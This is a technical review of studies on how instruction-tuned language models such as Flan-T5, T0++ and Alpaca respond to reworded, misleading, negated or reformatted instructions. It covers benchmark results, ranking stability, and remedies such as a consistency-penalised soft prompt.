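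| Alpaca-13B | 49.1 ± 2.3 | 43.9 ± 4.9 | 5.2 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 14.0 |

The last standard deviation, 4.9, corrects the 14.0 listed by Sun and colleagues. For the other models' new wordings, they averaged the four groups' standard deviations, and the same calculation gives 4.9 for Alpaca-13B.

### How large the drop was

In the preprint, Sun and colleagues write that new wordings lowered accuracy by more than five points on average and by 6.9 points for Flan-T5-11B, but their results show drops of 3.8 and 2.2 points, respectively. Both larger figures also appear in the version they submitted to the ICLR conference. In the abstract of the version published there in 2024, they give no average and write only that new wordings consistently lower performance, "sometimes substantially so".

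Two datasets account for about half of the average drop. On WinoWhy, a two-class task about the reasons behind answers to coreference puzzles, T0++ fell from 99.6 per cent with seen wordings to 60.9 with new ones. The other four models scored between 50 and 77 per cent with seen wordings, so the near-perfect score looks more like a quirk of the test than real ability. Alpaca's entire loss on multi-class tasks came from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset, where the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 51.4 to 18.1 and the larger one from 54.9 to 23.6. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33, so the models probably tended to choose one wrong answer under the new wordings. Both Alpaca models did slightly better with new wordings on the only other multi-class task, identifying languages.

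Without WinoWhy and VitaminC, the average drop across the five models is about 1.8 points. The two Flan-T5 models still lose 3.1 and 2.2 points, while T0++ loses less than 1 and the Alpaca models lose about 1.5 each. So the evidence for a typical loss of a few points is strongest for Flan-T5. Even so, if MMLU counts as one dataset, Flan-T5-11B did worse with new wordings on 11 of 15 datasets and better on the other four.

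The increase in spread was more general, with the standard deviation rising for all five models and more than doubling for four. On a task of matching Python code to an English description, Flan-T5-11B scored 83.6 ± 1.7 with seen wordings and 72.9 ± 22.2 with new ones. Some of the students' instructions must have worked about as well as the familiar ones while others failed badly. Someone who writes a new instruction for such a model therefore faces unpredictable performance more than a small, consistent drop.

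Sun and colleagues also tested summarisation, including on datasets that Flan-T5 had seen in training. On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, Flan-T5-3B's word overlap with the reference summaries fell from 41.5 to 32.3 under newly written instructions. BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their word representations, stayed at 95.3. The new instructions therefore changed which words the model used, but may not have made the summaries worse.

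### Whether unfamiliar wording caused the drop

Sun and colleagues chose seen instructions general enough to use for every task in a category, such as "Pick one category for the following text." The students wrote new instructions for each BIG-bench Lite task separately. They could leave out information they thought distracting, and could ask for either the text of an answer or its letter. Besides being new to the models, the students' instructions therefore differed from the seen ones in detail, content and answer format, any of which could widen the spread.

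MMLU offers a fairer comparison because the students wrote general question-answering instructions for all 57 subjects, so both sets of wordings were generic. The average drop was only 0.8 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a chance resemblance between the new MMLU instructions and the seen ones. The result would also fit if much of the loss on BIG-bench Lite came from differences other than novelty.

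A second experiment gives more support to familiarity. For seven BIG-bench datasets, Sun and colleagues searched the Flan training data by hand for the instruction belonging to the most similar task, so that the seen wordings would be specific too. They also tried a seen instruction from an unrelated task with the same kind of output. For identifying languages, the unrelated instruction told the model to name the category to which four words belong. These are the average accuracies:

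| Instruction | Flan-T5-3B | Flan-T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen, from the most similar training task | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| Seen, from an unrelated task | 52.2 | 57.4 |
| New, written by the students | 55.3 | 56.8 |
| New, written by the designer of the task | 44.2 | 56.4 |

Instructions taken from similar training tasks scored about 3 points higher than the students' instructions on both models, even though both sets were specific. This is the study's best evidence that familiar wording itself helps, although the researchers chose the training instructions themselves.

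Sun and colleagues put more emphasis on another result: on the 11-billion-parameter model, a seen instruction for the wrong task beat a correct new one. They concluded that tuned models may rely too much on having seen an instruction in training. However, the lead was only 0.6 points, with standard deviations of about 2 across wordings, and the wrong instruction was ahead on four of the seven datasets. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 3 points behind the students' instructions. The safer conclusion is that a correct new instruction gave the larger model little information beyond what it could get from the item and a familiar request for the same kind of answer. The instruction still mattered, since a nonsensical one lowered the larger model's accuracy to 39.3.

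All the writers in this experiment knew how people usually prompt language models. Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), a team that included two of the same researchers, collected prompts from medical doctors instead for their follow-up, *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*. Performance varied substantially with the phrasing for all seven models tested, and models trained on clinical text were especially sensitive to it. When the models predicted whether patients would die, the choice among valid instructions also changed how much performance differed between demographic groups.

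### Model size and distance from familiar wordings

Performance did not clearly drop less in larger models. Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison on Flan-T5 models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters and later added Flan-UL2, a related model with 20 billion. The average drop was 3.1 points at 3 billion parameters, 2.2 at 11 billion and about 1.5 at 20 billion, but on question answering the drops at those sizes were 3.0, 3.4 and 3.4 points. In a regression over all the datasets, size explained 0.2 per cent of the variation, and the trend towards smaller drops was not statistically significant.

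The trend is no clearer among smaller models. The 80-million-parameter model often scored close to chance under any wording, so its scores had little room to fall. On VitaminC, the 780-million-parameter model fell from 72.6 to 36.4 under new wordings, while the next smaller and next larger models lost nothing. Better pretraining didn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording either. When Sun and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca's data, it scored higher than the original LLaMA, but the gap between seen and new wordings shrank on some task types and grew on others.

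Sun and colleagues tested whether a model does worse on new instructions the more they differ from those seen in training. For each prompt, they recorded the activations in Flan-T5-11B's second-to-last layer as it produced the first token of its answer. They then measured the distance from each new instruction to the nearest seen one. The average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where accuracy fell by 0.5 points, and 37.9 on question answering in BIG-bench Lite, where it fell by 3.4 points. Across individual datasets, however, the relationship was weak (p = 0.08).

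A representation so close to the output reflects the answer the model is about to give as well as how it interprets the instruction. If a new wording leads the model to a different answer, that alone can increase the distance. So the correlation doesn't show that the unfamiliarity of the phrasing caused the error.

### Training a prefix to make answers agree

The distance results led Sun and colleagues to a remedy. They froze the tuned model and put ten learned vectors, a soft prompt, before every input. They then trained only those vectors, using about 1,000 examples from each model's own training data and several paraphrases of each instruction by GPT-4. The training loss has two parts:

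L = (1 − λ) L_CE + λ L_KL

L_KL = 1/(N − 1) × the sum of KL(ŷ_i ‖ ŷ_r) over the paraphrases i and over the positions in the output

Here r is the original instruction, N is the number of wordings including the original, and ŷ is the model's probability distribution over the next token. L_CE is the ordinary loss on the correct output under the original instruction. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1 under the original wording, but gives each 0.5 under a paraphrase, the divergence is 0.51. The penalty does not depend on which answer is right, so the ordinary loss has to keep the answer under the original wording correct while the penalty moves the answers under the paraphrases towards it. Sun and colleagues set λ to 0.8, which gives agreement most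 of the weight.

These are the accuracies on the students' wordings, with standard deviations for BIG-bench Lite:

| Training | Flan-T5-3B, MMLU | Flan-T5-3B, BIG-bench Lite | Alpaca-7B, MMLU | Alpaca-7B, BIG-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 47.5 | 51.9 ± 9.6 | 39.7 | 42.9 ± 5.5 |
| Soft prompt, without the penalty | 47.6 | 52.1 ± 9.9 | 40.0 | 43.0 ± 6.1 |
| Soft prompt, with the penalty | 47.9 | 53.7 ± 5.9 | 41.8 | 46.6 ± 3.6 |
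| All parameters, on the paraphrases | 40.1 | 42.3 ± 8.8 | 39.1 | 42.1 ± 4.9 |

Accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 3.7 points, but the spread on BIG-bench Lite fell by more than a third for both models. Nearly all of the benefit came from the penalty, since the soft prompt had almost no effect without it. On BIG-bench Lite, the gap between seen and new wordings shrank from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca.

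The reason for the benefit is less certain than the benefit itself. For Flan-T5, the new wordings moved closest to the seen ones on two-class tasks, where accuracy also rose most. But on question answering they moved slightly further away, and accuracy still rose a little. Sadrieh and Štefánik applied a similar penalty while tuning whole models, and in the smaller model it transferred badly to new tasks.

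Training all the parameters on the paraphrases hurt performance, especially for Flan-T5, which lost more than 7 points on each benchmark. Sun and colleagues blame catastrophic forgetting, in which further training on a small dataset overwrites what a model learned earlier. In another test, they avoided this by adding the paraphrases to the original data and tuning again from the start. The gap on MMLU then barely narrowed, from 0.6 to 0.5 points for Flan-T5 and from 2.2 to 2.1 for Alpaca. This resembles FLAN's finding that extra templates made little difference, although the paraphrases covered only about 2% of Alpaca's instructions.

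Demonstrations also narrowed the gap, as *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* had reported for a tuned T5. With one solved example in the prompt, Alpaca-7B's gap on MMLU fell from 2.2 points to 1.1. But the result depended on which examples were chosen, and accuracy varied more as Sun and colleagues added more examples.

### The same inputs under two descriptions

Sun and colleagues compared seen and new wordings on the same tasks, but a new instruction may also describe a new kind of task. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined that case in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, keeping the inputs fixed. They used four datasets for relation extraction, which means identifying how two people or things in a sentence are related. One prompt asked the models to classify the relation, a task absent from their tuning data. The other presented the same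 sentence as a multiple-choice question, a familiar kind of task.

Each description had four wordings, and each test used 1,000 examples. The table shows how F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall, changed when the prompt switched from the familiar task to the unfamiliar one. The Vicuna model was tuned on conversations that users had shared, and WizardLM was tuned on instructions rewritten to be more complex.

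| Model | TACRED | RETACRED | TACREV | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-3B | +4.1 | −14.5 | +3.2 | −4.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | −4.1 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −18.9 |
| T0++ 11B | −6.4 | −15.5 | −6.4 | +15.0 |
| Alpaca-7B | −6.5 | −24.2 | −6.6 | +5.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | −13.1 | −2.0 | −12.4 | +0.7 |
| WizardLM-13B | −5.1 | −20.6 | −4.3 | +1.6 |

Performance fell in 18 of the 24 comparisons, and on average for every model. Four of the six increases were on SemEval, where the models that improved had scored 5.1 or less on the 19-option multiple-choice version. Those increases are weak evidence about robustness. Flan-T5-3B's increases on TACRED and TACREV are stronger evidence, because it scored above 50 under both descriptions.

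Fixing the inputs removes one source of error, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The multiple-choice version states each relation in a sentence, for example that Richard Gage is an employee of the American Institute of Architects, while the classification version lists labels such as "per:employee_of". The sentences may be easier for a model to judge than the labels, however the request is phrased.

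The variation within each description is more informative about rewording. Ni and colleagues wrote three new phrasings of the familiar multiple-choice task, and the standard deviation of Flan-T5-11B's scores across the four wordings was 0.1 to 1.3 points, depending on the dataset. For the unfamiliar task, it was 2.4 to 3.8 points. These are rough estimates because each task had only four wordings, but they suggest that new phrasing does less harm when the task is familiar.

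### How often rewording changes the ranking of models

A drop of a few points matters more if its size varies between models, because the choice of wording can then decide which model looks best. Mizrahi and colleagues studied this using about 6.5 million answers from 20 models on 39 tasks. Their main evaluation covered 16 openly available tuned models, including T0++ and five sizes of Flan-T5.

For 25 of the tasks, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write paraphrases in three ways. It rephrased an existing instruction, described the task and then wrote instructions for it, or did these two steps in separate stages that also used examples. The researchers checked every paraphrase by hand and kept about 4,400, or 90 per cent of those for LMentry and 84 per cent of those for BIG-Bench Hard. LMentry is a benchmark of simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter. The other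 14 tasks came from BIG-bench Lite, with instructions that Sun and colleagues had collected. Those instructions were newer than the models, so they could not have been in the models' training data.

To measure whether different wordings rank models in the same order, Mizrahi and colleagues used Kendall's W. With m wordings and n models, let R_i be the sum of model i's ranks over all the wordings, and R̄ the average of those sums. Then:

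W = 12 Σ (R_i − R̄)² / (m² (n³ − n))

Suppose three models are ranked under each of two wordings. If both wordings give the order 1, 2, 3, the models' rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and W is 1. If the second wording reverses the order, every sum is 4, and W is 0. The table shows the range of W over the tasks in each benchmark, and the number of tasks on which the wording made a statistically significant difference to performance.

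| Benchmark | Writers of the new wordings | Kendall's W | Tasks with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMentry | GPT-3.5 | 0.27 to 0.54 | 10 of 10 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | GPT-3.5 | 0.63 to 0.87 | 11 of 15 |
| BIG-bench Lite | Graduate students | 0.32 to 0.91 | 7 of 14 |

On 15 of the 25 tasks with generated paraphrases, at least one pair of wordings ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. On one LMentry task, both Alpaca models came last under one wording and near the top under another. But these pairs are extreme cases. A task with 200 wordings has 19,900 pairs, and Mizrahi and colleagues tested each wording on only 100 items, so chance alone could reorder models with similar scores. W is a better measure because it uses every wording, though chance lowers it too.

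Some of the disagreement on LMentry may come from the format of the answers. The researchers added an example of the expected answer format to every BIG-Bench Hard prompt, and the rankings on that benchmark agreed much more closely. On LMentry, LLaMA-based models got less than 5 per cent of their answers correct under many paraphrases. In a rhyming task, Vicuna-13B scored 74 per cent under its best wording but averaged 15 per cent. It could evidently do the task, so under most wordings it may have misinterpreted the request or answered in a format that the scoring program rejected.

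A benchmark's original wording can also overstate performance. With the original instructions, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of the ten LMentry tasks. In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, Mizrahi and colleagues found that the original instruction beat the estimated average over paraphrases in 72.5 per cent of cases. For davinci, the oldest of the four, the advantage averaged 21 points. However, the original instruction was seldom the best one. For text-davinci-002, wordings found by searching the paraphrases raised accuracy above 90 per cent on eight of the ten tasks.

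## From long definitions to short prompts

A paraphrase usually keeps roughly the length and layout of the original, but real requests can differ much more from the training data. A model tuned on definitions of fifty words or more may get a six-word prompt with no examples, a style it didn't see in training. In *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, Gu and colleagues tuned T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, then tested them on prompts progressively further from the training ones, starting with damaged definitions, then definitions rewritten by other people, and finally short prompts.

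### Damaged definitions

Gu and colleagues damaged the definitions of the test tasks in several ways. They deleted stop words (common words such as "the" and "of"), replaced five to ten words with words predicted by BERT, an older language model, shuffled all the words, reordered the sentences, or substituted the definition of a different task. They tested the smaller model both with the definition alone and with two correct demonstrations added.

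The table shows its results on four types of English task. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference, first without demonstrations and then with them. Dialogue acts are the purposes of utterances, such as asking a question, and answerability means whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question.

| Definition | Entailment | Dialogue acts | Answerability | Word analogies |
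|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 / 46.6 | 43.2 / 57.0 | 49.8 / 63.6 | 19.7 / 51.8 |
| Sentences reordered | 40.0 / 45.2 | 42.4 / 54.4 | 49.9 / 62.2 | 16.4 / 50.1 |
| Five to ten words replaced | 33.8 / 43.9 | 35.9 / 50.0 | 48.7 / 60.3 | 18.2 / 51.6 |
| Stop words deleted | 31.6 / 44.5 | 28.7 / 49.9 | 44.2 / 63.2 | 7.6 / 50.5 |
| All words shuffled | 8.6 / 41.5 | 7.8 / 49.7 | 20.1 / 59.4 | 14.2 / 50.5 |
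| Another task's definition | 1.2 / 28.3 | 2.7 / 33.8 | 2.4 / 53.3 | 1.8 / 38.2 |

Across the six task types scored by exact match, shuffling the words lowered the average from 39.8 to 12.2 without demonstrations, but only from 52.6 to 49.1 with them. When the only instruction was another task's definition, the model was right 1 to 3 per cent of the time on the four types in the table. That is far worse than guessing among the permitted labels, so the definition was affecting the model's answers, probably because the model was attempting the task it described.

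Gu and colleagues conclude that a random instruction with demonstrations "mostly outperforms" a correct instruction alone. Their exact-match results for the smaller model are more even. The random instruction with demonstrations did better on answerability, coreference and word analogies, and worse on entailment, dialogue acts and cause-and-effect tasks. It averaged 40.1, compared with 39.8 for the correct instruction alone. On tasks in other languages, it did better on only one of four types. The conclusion may fit tasks with longer answers better, since demonstrations raised the score on all six of those types in English.

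Even a tie is surprising, because one of the two prompts describes the wrong task. Two demonstrations show what an answer looks like, including which labels to use and how long it should be. For word analogies, they also make the rule fairly clear, and the model scored nearly twice as high with demonstrations and a wrong definition as with the correct definition alone. Two entailment demonstrations leave the rule much less clear. Answers of "1" and "0" could mean that the second sentence follows or doesn't, that it is true or false, or something else, so the definition has to specify which. On entailment, the wrong definition lowered the model's score by 18 points even with demonstrations.

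The model therefore seems to get the form of the answer mainly from the demonstrations, and the rule from whichever part of the prompt makes it clearer. For entailment, it may have learned little beyond the form, because its best score with an original definition, 46.6, is only a little above the 43 that Wang and colleagues got by copying a demonstration's answer.

Gu and colleagues tested the larger model only with demonstrations, and report that damage to individual words caused occasional drops in a few task types. But shuffling the words lowered its exact-match average from 59.2 to 48.3, about three times the smaller model's loss. Scores on five of the six task types fell by more than 5 points, with answerability falling from 68.0 to 47.2. The larger model apparently made more use of the definition, which made it more sensitive to damage. For a model meant to follow instructions, this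 sensitivity is arguably better than the smaller model's stability, which came partly from hardly needing the definition.

Damaging the instructions can do less harm during training. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), researchers removed the stop words from every instruction in Dolly, a set of instructions with answers, and tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. On ordinary test prompts, this model beat one tuned on the intact instructions on several benchmarks, including MMLU with five demonstrations. A model tuned on instructions with a quarter of their words shuffled scored highest on two other benchmarks. The researchers suggest that a model can often infer the task from the input, as the models of Puri and colleagues probably did.

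### Definitions by three other writers

For the second test, Gu and colleagues chose 23 English tasks, two from each type except grammar correction, which has only one. Three graduate students in natural language processing each wrote a new definition of every task, using its name, its original definition and ten labelled items, so each task had four definitions, including the original. Two checkers sent a new definition back until they agreed that it was valid and different enough from the original.

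The new definitions lowered the average score over the 12 task types very little, by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 0.8 for the larger. The largest losses were 5.4 points on dialogue acts for the smaller model and 5.3 on coreference for the larger. On entailment, the smaller model did better with the new definitions, scoring 52.7 on average against 44.8 with the original.

Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models are considerably robust to paraphrase when they have demonstrations. Every prompt in this test had them. In the first test, putting the definition's words in random order lowered the smaller model's score by only 3.5 points when the prompt included demonstrations. A careful paraphrase would be unlikely to lower the score more, whether or not the model could interpret it. To measure how well the models understood the new definitions, the researchers would have had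 to repeat the test with definitions alone.

### Short prompts without demonstrations

The third test used DiversePrompt, a dataset of 24 simple tasks with an average of almost eight prompts each. The prompts average 10.75 words, about a fifth the length of a definition in Super-NaturalInstructions, and include no demonstrations.

The smaller model scored 5 or less out of 100 on 13 of the 24 tasks, and the larger model on seven. The smaller model gave the correct plural of a noun 0.8 per cent of the time, and the larger one 55 per cent. On sentiment they scored 34 and 49 per cent, no better than guessing between two labels. A model with 3 billion parameters has very likely learned to form English plurals, so it probably misinterpreted the request or answered in the wrong form.

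Scores also varied more between prompts than they did in the paraphrase test. The table gives two prompts for each of three tasks, with the larger model's ROUGE-L scores.

| Task | Lower-scoring prompt | Score | Higher-scoring prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | "Which of the following sentences is the cause?" | 21.2 | "The input is a cause and effect, write the cause" | 44.8 |
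| Pick out animals | "List which of the following are animals" | 21.5 | "Extract all animals from the input list" | 35.3 |
| Negate a sentence | "Negate the following sentence:" | 68.9 | "Write a negated version of the given sentence" | 82.8 |

Gu and colleagues suggest that commands work better than questions, and that verbs with one clear sense, such as "write" and "extract", work better than "output" and "list", which can also be nouns. They drew these rules from only four tasks, after seeing the scores, and there are exceptions. On the task of turning sentences into the passive, for example, the lowest-scoring prompt began with "Write".

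The test doesn't isolate the effect of short prompts, because it also changed the tasks and removed the demonstrations. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks, such as adding numbers or finding the second letter of a word, are unlike those in the training data. They argue that the model also did badly on familiar kinds of task, but they compare its translation scores with its scores for writing titles, and a ROUGE-L score of 24.6 for titles doesn't show what to expect for translation.

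### Converting prompts to a single format

Liang and colleagues tested similar short prompts with and without the familiar layout, which makes it possible to separate some of these causes. Their data included long definitions, short templates, and CrossFit, a collection whose instructions may be just a keyword such as "Summarize:".

To convert an instruction from one format to another, they showed GPT-3.5 a few pairs of instructions for the same task in both formats, followed by the new instruction:

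t_new = LLM(s_new, [s₁, t₁], …, [s_k, t_k])

Each s is an instruction in the original format, and each t is its counterpart in the target format. One pair matches "Translate to Spanish" with a two-sentence definition that describes the input and the required output. GPT-3.5 then writes a definition in the same style for the new task.

Their first experiment converted only the test prompts, for the T5 model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. The test tasks were the same as, or similar to, that collection's own. The fixed rules added demonstrations but, unlike GPT-3.5, wrote no new definitions. The gains in ROUGE-L differed between the sources of the prompts:

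| Source of the test prompts | Unchanged | Converted by rules | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiversePrompt | 4.7 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| FLAN | 20.8 | 44.8 | 46.3 |
| CrossFit | 3.9 | 56.0 | 60.1 |
| P3 | 13.6 | 32.7 | 34.7 |

On DiversePrompt, the rules recovered 40 points, and a full definition added only 0.3. Most of the models' trouble with these prompts therefore seems to come from the missing demonstrations and unfamiliar layout rather than the short wording. Rewriting helped most with CrossFit, whose keywords contain the least information about the task.

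The wording mattered more when going from long definitions to short templates. When Liang and colleagues tuned the model on FLAN and tested it on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, it scored 28.3 after conversion by rules and 43.0 after GPT-3.5 turned the definitions into FLAN-style templates. So a model tuned on short templates struggled with long definitions, as T0 had.

In the second experiment, Liang and colleagues converted the training data. They combined Super-NaturalInstructions with CrossFit, FLAN or P3, removed any data that overlapped with the test, and tested the tuned models on the usual Super-NaturalInstructions prompts. The average score was 56.5 with the added collections in their own formats, 57.1 after conversion by rules and 56.9 after rewriting by GPT-3.5. Rewriting therefore did slightly worse than the rules on average, although they write that it did slightly better.

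A gain of 0.4 points is also too small to rely on. GPT-3.5 sometimes changed a task's meaning or invented restrictions, so Liang and colleagues had it write several versions and preferred those that led another language model to give the correct answer to a solved example the highest probability. At test time, choosing the best of 16 versions raised the score on P3 prompts from 38.3 to 39.8. In training, using one, two, four, eight or 16 versions gave scores of 56.1, 57.6, 56.5, 57.0 and 56.3. These scores follow no pattern, and the largest difference between them, 1.5 points, is nearly four times the gain from rewriting.

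Converting formats helped somewhat more when there was less data. With 20 training tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and the same 20 from P3, using one format for all of them raised the score from 46.3 to 47.6. When the 20 P3 tasks were different, the score rose from 45.3 to 47.7. Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should add varied tasks but keep the format consistent.

### When to unify formats and when to vary them

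That advice conflicts with Flan 2022, whose makers deliberately varied the layout of their prompts. The two approaches suit different tests. When Liang and colleagues converted their training data to a given format, they always tested on prompts in that format, so practice with other formats can help a model only indirectly. They acknowledge that their method assumes the user knows the target format, which users of a public chatbot generally don't.

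A model tuned on a single fixed prompt can learn to ignore the instruction. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with the moves always called up, down, left and right. They then changed the names in the prompt, for example to the numbers 1 to 4. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 98 per cent of puzzles with the original names and none with new ones. When the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words, the model succeeded 93 per cent of the time, so it could still solve the puzzles but was ignoring the new names.

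Varying the prompts during training fixed this. When each training example named the four moves with randomly chosen words, the same model solved 84 to 92 per cent of puzzles with three new sets of names, and 91 per cent with the original names. A Llama model improved just as much. However, the Qwen model's success rate on larger puzzles with two boxes fell from 19 to 9 per cent. Unlike a paraphrase, a new set of names changes the correct answer, so the model has to use the instruction to succeed.

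Tuning on a single prompt format can be enough for a model to handle others when the input alone reveals the task. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) describes small models tuned with one format to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Their accuracy stayed high with two other formats, including one that had caused a sharp drop before tuning. But these models were trained on only one task, so their stability doesn't show that they would follow a different request about the same review.

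Consistency clearly helps with the parts of a prompt that a developer controls. Chatbot software puts each request into a chat template, a fixed frame of markers that show who is speaking. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tuned the same model with different frames. They found that using the same frame in training and testing was crucial for mathematics problems and for instructions with strict formal requirements, but made little difference on tests of knowledge such as MMLU. They also found that prompts with the full chat template produced less varied stories than bare requests. A developer can keep the frame fixed and still vary the requests inside it.

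Varied training seems to help most with forms of prompt that the training data covers. Sadrieh found that training on many templates instead of one helped on new tasks with new templates, but helped more on new examples of the training tasks, with templates the multi-template models had seen. Developers who vary formats therefore have reason to include the kinds of request they expect, not just many wordings in one style.

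Researchers are still building tests for wider changes of style. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) trains models, mostly with narrative instructions, to describe how people speak, then tests them with 36 unfamiliar instructions. These include requests for strict data formats, numerical ratings and answers of limited length. As in the DiversePrompt test, the required output changes along with the style of the request, so a low score could reflect difficulty with either.

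Developers can also rewrite requests as they arrive, which is how Liang and colleagues got their largest gains. They also trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to do the rewriting in place of GPT-3.5. With about 3,000 training examples for GPT-J, the tuned T5 averaged 45.8, less than a point below its average with GPT-3.5. But on CrossFit's keywords, GPT-J did worse than the fixed rules. The rewriting model still has to interpret the unfamiliar request, so this approach moves the robustness problem to another model without removing it.

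## Misleading and emptied instructions

A model that ignores its instructions gives the same answers when someone rewords them, which may explain some of the stability in the experiments so far. One tuned T5 did about as well with a random definition and demonstrations as with the correct definition alone. Flan-T5-11B did about as well with a familiar instruction for the wrong task as with a correct new one. Stable answers to paraphrases are evidence of understanding only if the model also changes its answers when the instruction's meaning changes.

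### One paraphrase and one negation

Two models might be equally good at judging entailment, such as whether the premise about children playing football entails the hypothesis that some children are outdoors. Only model A uses the instruction, while model B judges entailment whenever it gets two sentences.

| Instruction | Correct answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | yes | yes | yes |
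| Paraphrase: Can we conclude the hypothesis from the premise? | yes | yes | yes |
| Negation: Does the premise fail to entail the hypothesis? | no | no | yes |

Now suppose both models judge entailment correctly on 80 of 100 items. Each gives identical answers to the original and the paraphrase, so a test of paraphrases can't tell them apart. Under the negation, model A still gets 80 items right, but model B gets only 20. Model B's average over the original and the negation is therefore 50 per cent, and it would be 50 per cent at any level of skill. If model B is right on a share a of the items under the original, it is right on the remaining 1 − a under the negation:

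(a + (1 − a)) / 2 = 0.5

Jang, Ye and Seo (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, made this comparison on nine datasets. They changed a word or two in each instruction, for example asking for an "inappropriate" ending to a sentence instead of an appropriate one. GPT-3, T0 and InstructGPT averaged about 50 per cent over the two versions on nearly every type of task. Random guessing would give the same average, but larger models did better on the original prompts and worse on the negated ones, as model B would if it became more skilled. Three 13-year-olds who answered a sample of the items beat the best method by an average of 31 points. Training small models on negated prompts improved their answers to those prompts but worsened their answers to the originals, leaving the average at about 50 per cent.

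### Instructions for the wrong task

In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 templates for entailment, most of which do not ask about entailment.

| Kind of template | Example |
|---|---|
| Instructive | {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? |
| Moderately misleading | {premise} Can that be paraphrased as: "{hypothesis}"? |
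| Extremely misleading | {premise} Is this a sports news? {hypothesis} |
| Irrelevant | {premise} If bonito flakes boil [too long] the stock becomes too strong. "{hypothesis}"? |
| Null | {premise} {hypothesis} |

In most of the experiments, a model was trained on 4 to 256 labelled examples in one template and then tested for accuracy. Models learned as fast from irrelevant templates as from instructive ones. This was true of ALBERT (235 million parameters), T5, T0 and GPT-3, although GPT-3 was given the examples as demonstrations instead of being trained on them. Models usually did much worse with null templates, so they weren't ignoring the extra text altogether.

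These results give little evidence about whether a model follows instructions, because the model can also learn the task from the labels. If the labels contradict the instruction, a good learner should follow the labels. Tests without labelled examples avoid this problem, but only the T0 models scored well above chance in them. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. The 11-billion-parameter version did worse with irrelevant and extremely misleading templates, but not with moderately misleading ones.

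T0++, which had trained on more datasets, did significantly better with instructive templates than with any other kind. But it scored 78 per cent on RTE with "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that followed this instruction would have answered "yes" every time and scored 52.7 per cent.

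The choice of answer words mattered more than the instruction. When ALBERT had to learn to answer "no" for entailment and "yes" for non-entailment, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22 points lower than with the usual answers. The smaller T0 learned faster from a template that used "yes" and "no" but asked whether the paragraph started with "the" than from a correct instruction that used "cat" and "dog".

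T0++ scored 72 per cent when the only text between the sentences was a complaint about English inflections. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions like this. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this on crowdworkers, who scored 79 per cent with the same complaint, though on items chosen to be easy. When people get two sentences and no usable request, many of them apparently guess that they should compare the two, so a model that does the same isn't showing a lack of understanding.

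People and models did respond differently to misleading instructions. The researchers chose items for which the stated task and entailment had opposite answers, so each answer showed which task the person or model was doing. People mostly did the stated task. T0++ and Flan-T5 tended to judge entailment instead, and GPT-3.5 did so to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved most like the crowdworkers, but when the instruction asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, it judged entailment on all five items, as T0++ did.

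### Training on emptied definitions

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, changed the instructions during tuning as well as testing. They tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions with the original definitions, with simplified ones, or with none. A simplified definition kept only the list of permitted answers, so it was empty for tasks without such a list, mostly writing tasks. On both classification and writing, models tuned with simplified definitions scored almost as well as models tuned with the originals.

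Every prompt in this experiment also contained two demonstrations, and a model can often work out the task from those. The result therefore shows only that full definitions added little to the demonstrations and a list of answers, not that the model could do the task without any information about it.

Kung and Peng also replaced the demonstration in each training prompt with one that had a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training items per task, the resulting models did almost as well as those trained on correct demonstrations. With 200, they were slightly behind. Yet wrong demonstrations at test time lowered every model's scores, mainly on analogy tasks. Even the models trained on wrong demonstrations used the relation between input and output in a new demonstration, an ability that probably came from pretraining.

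Kung and Peng compared their model with a baseline that picks one of the permitted answers at random, to measure how much of the benefit of tuning came from learning the output format. The table shows results for classification tasks.

| Method | Answers in a permitted form | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| T5 before tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 tuned on one item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice of a permitted answer | 100% | 42.6% |
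| T5 tuned on 200 items per task | not given | 52% |

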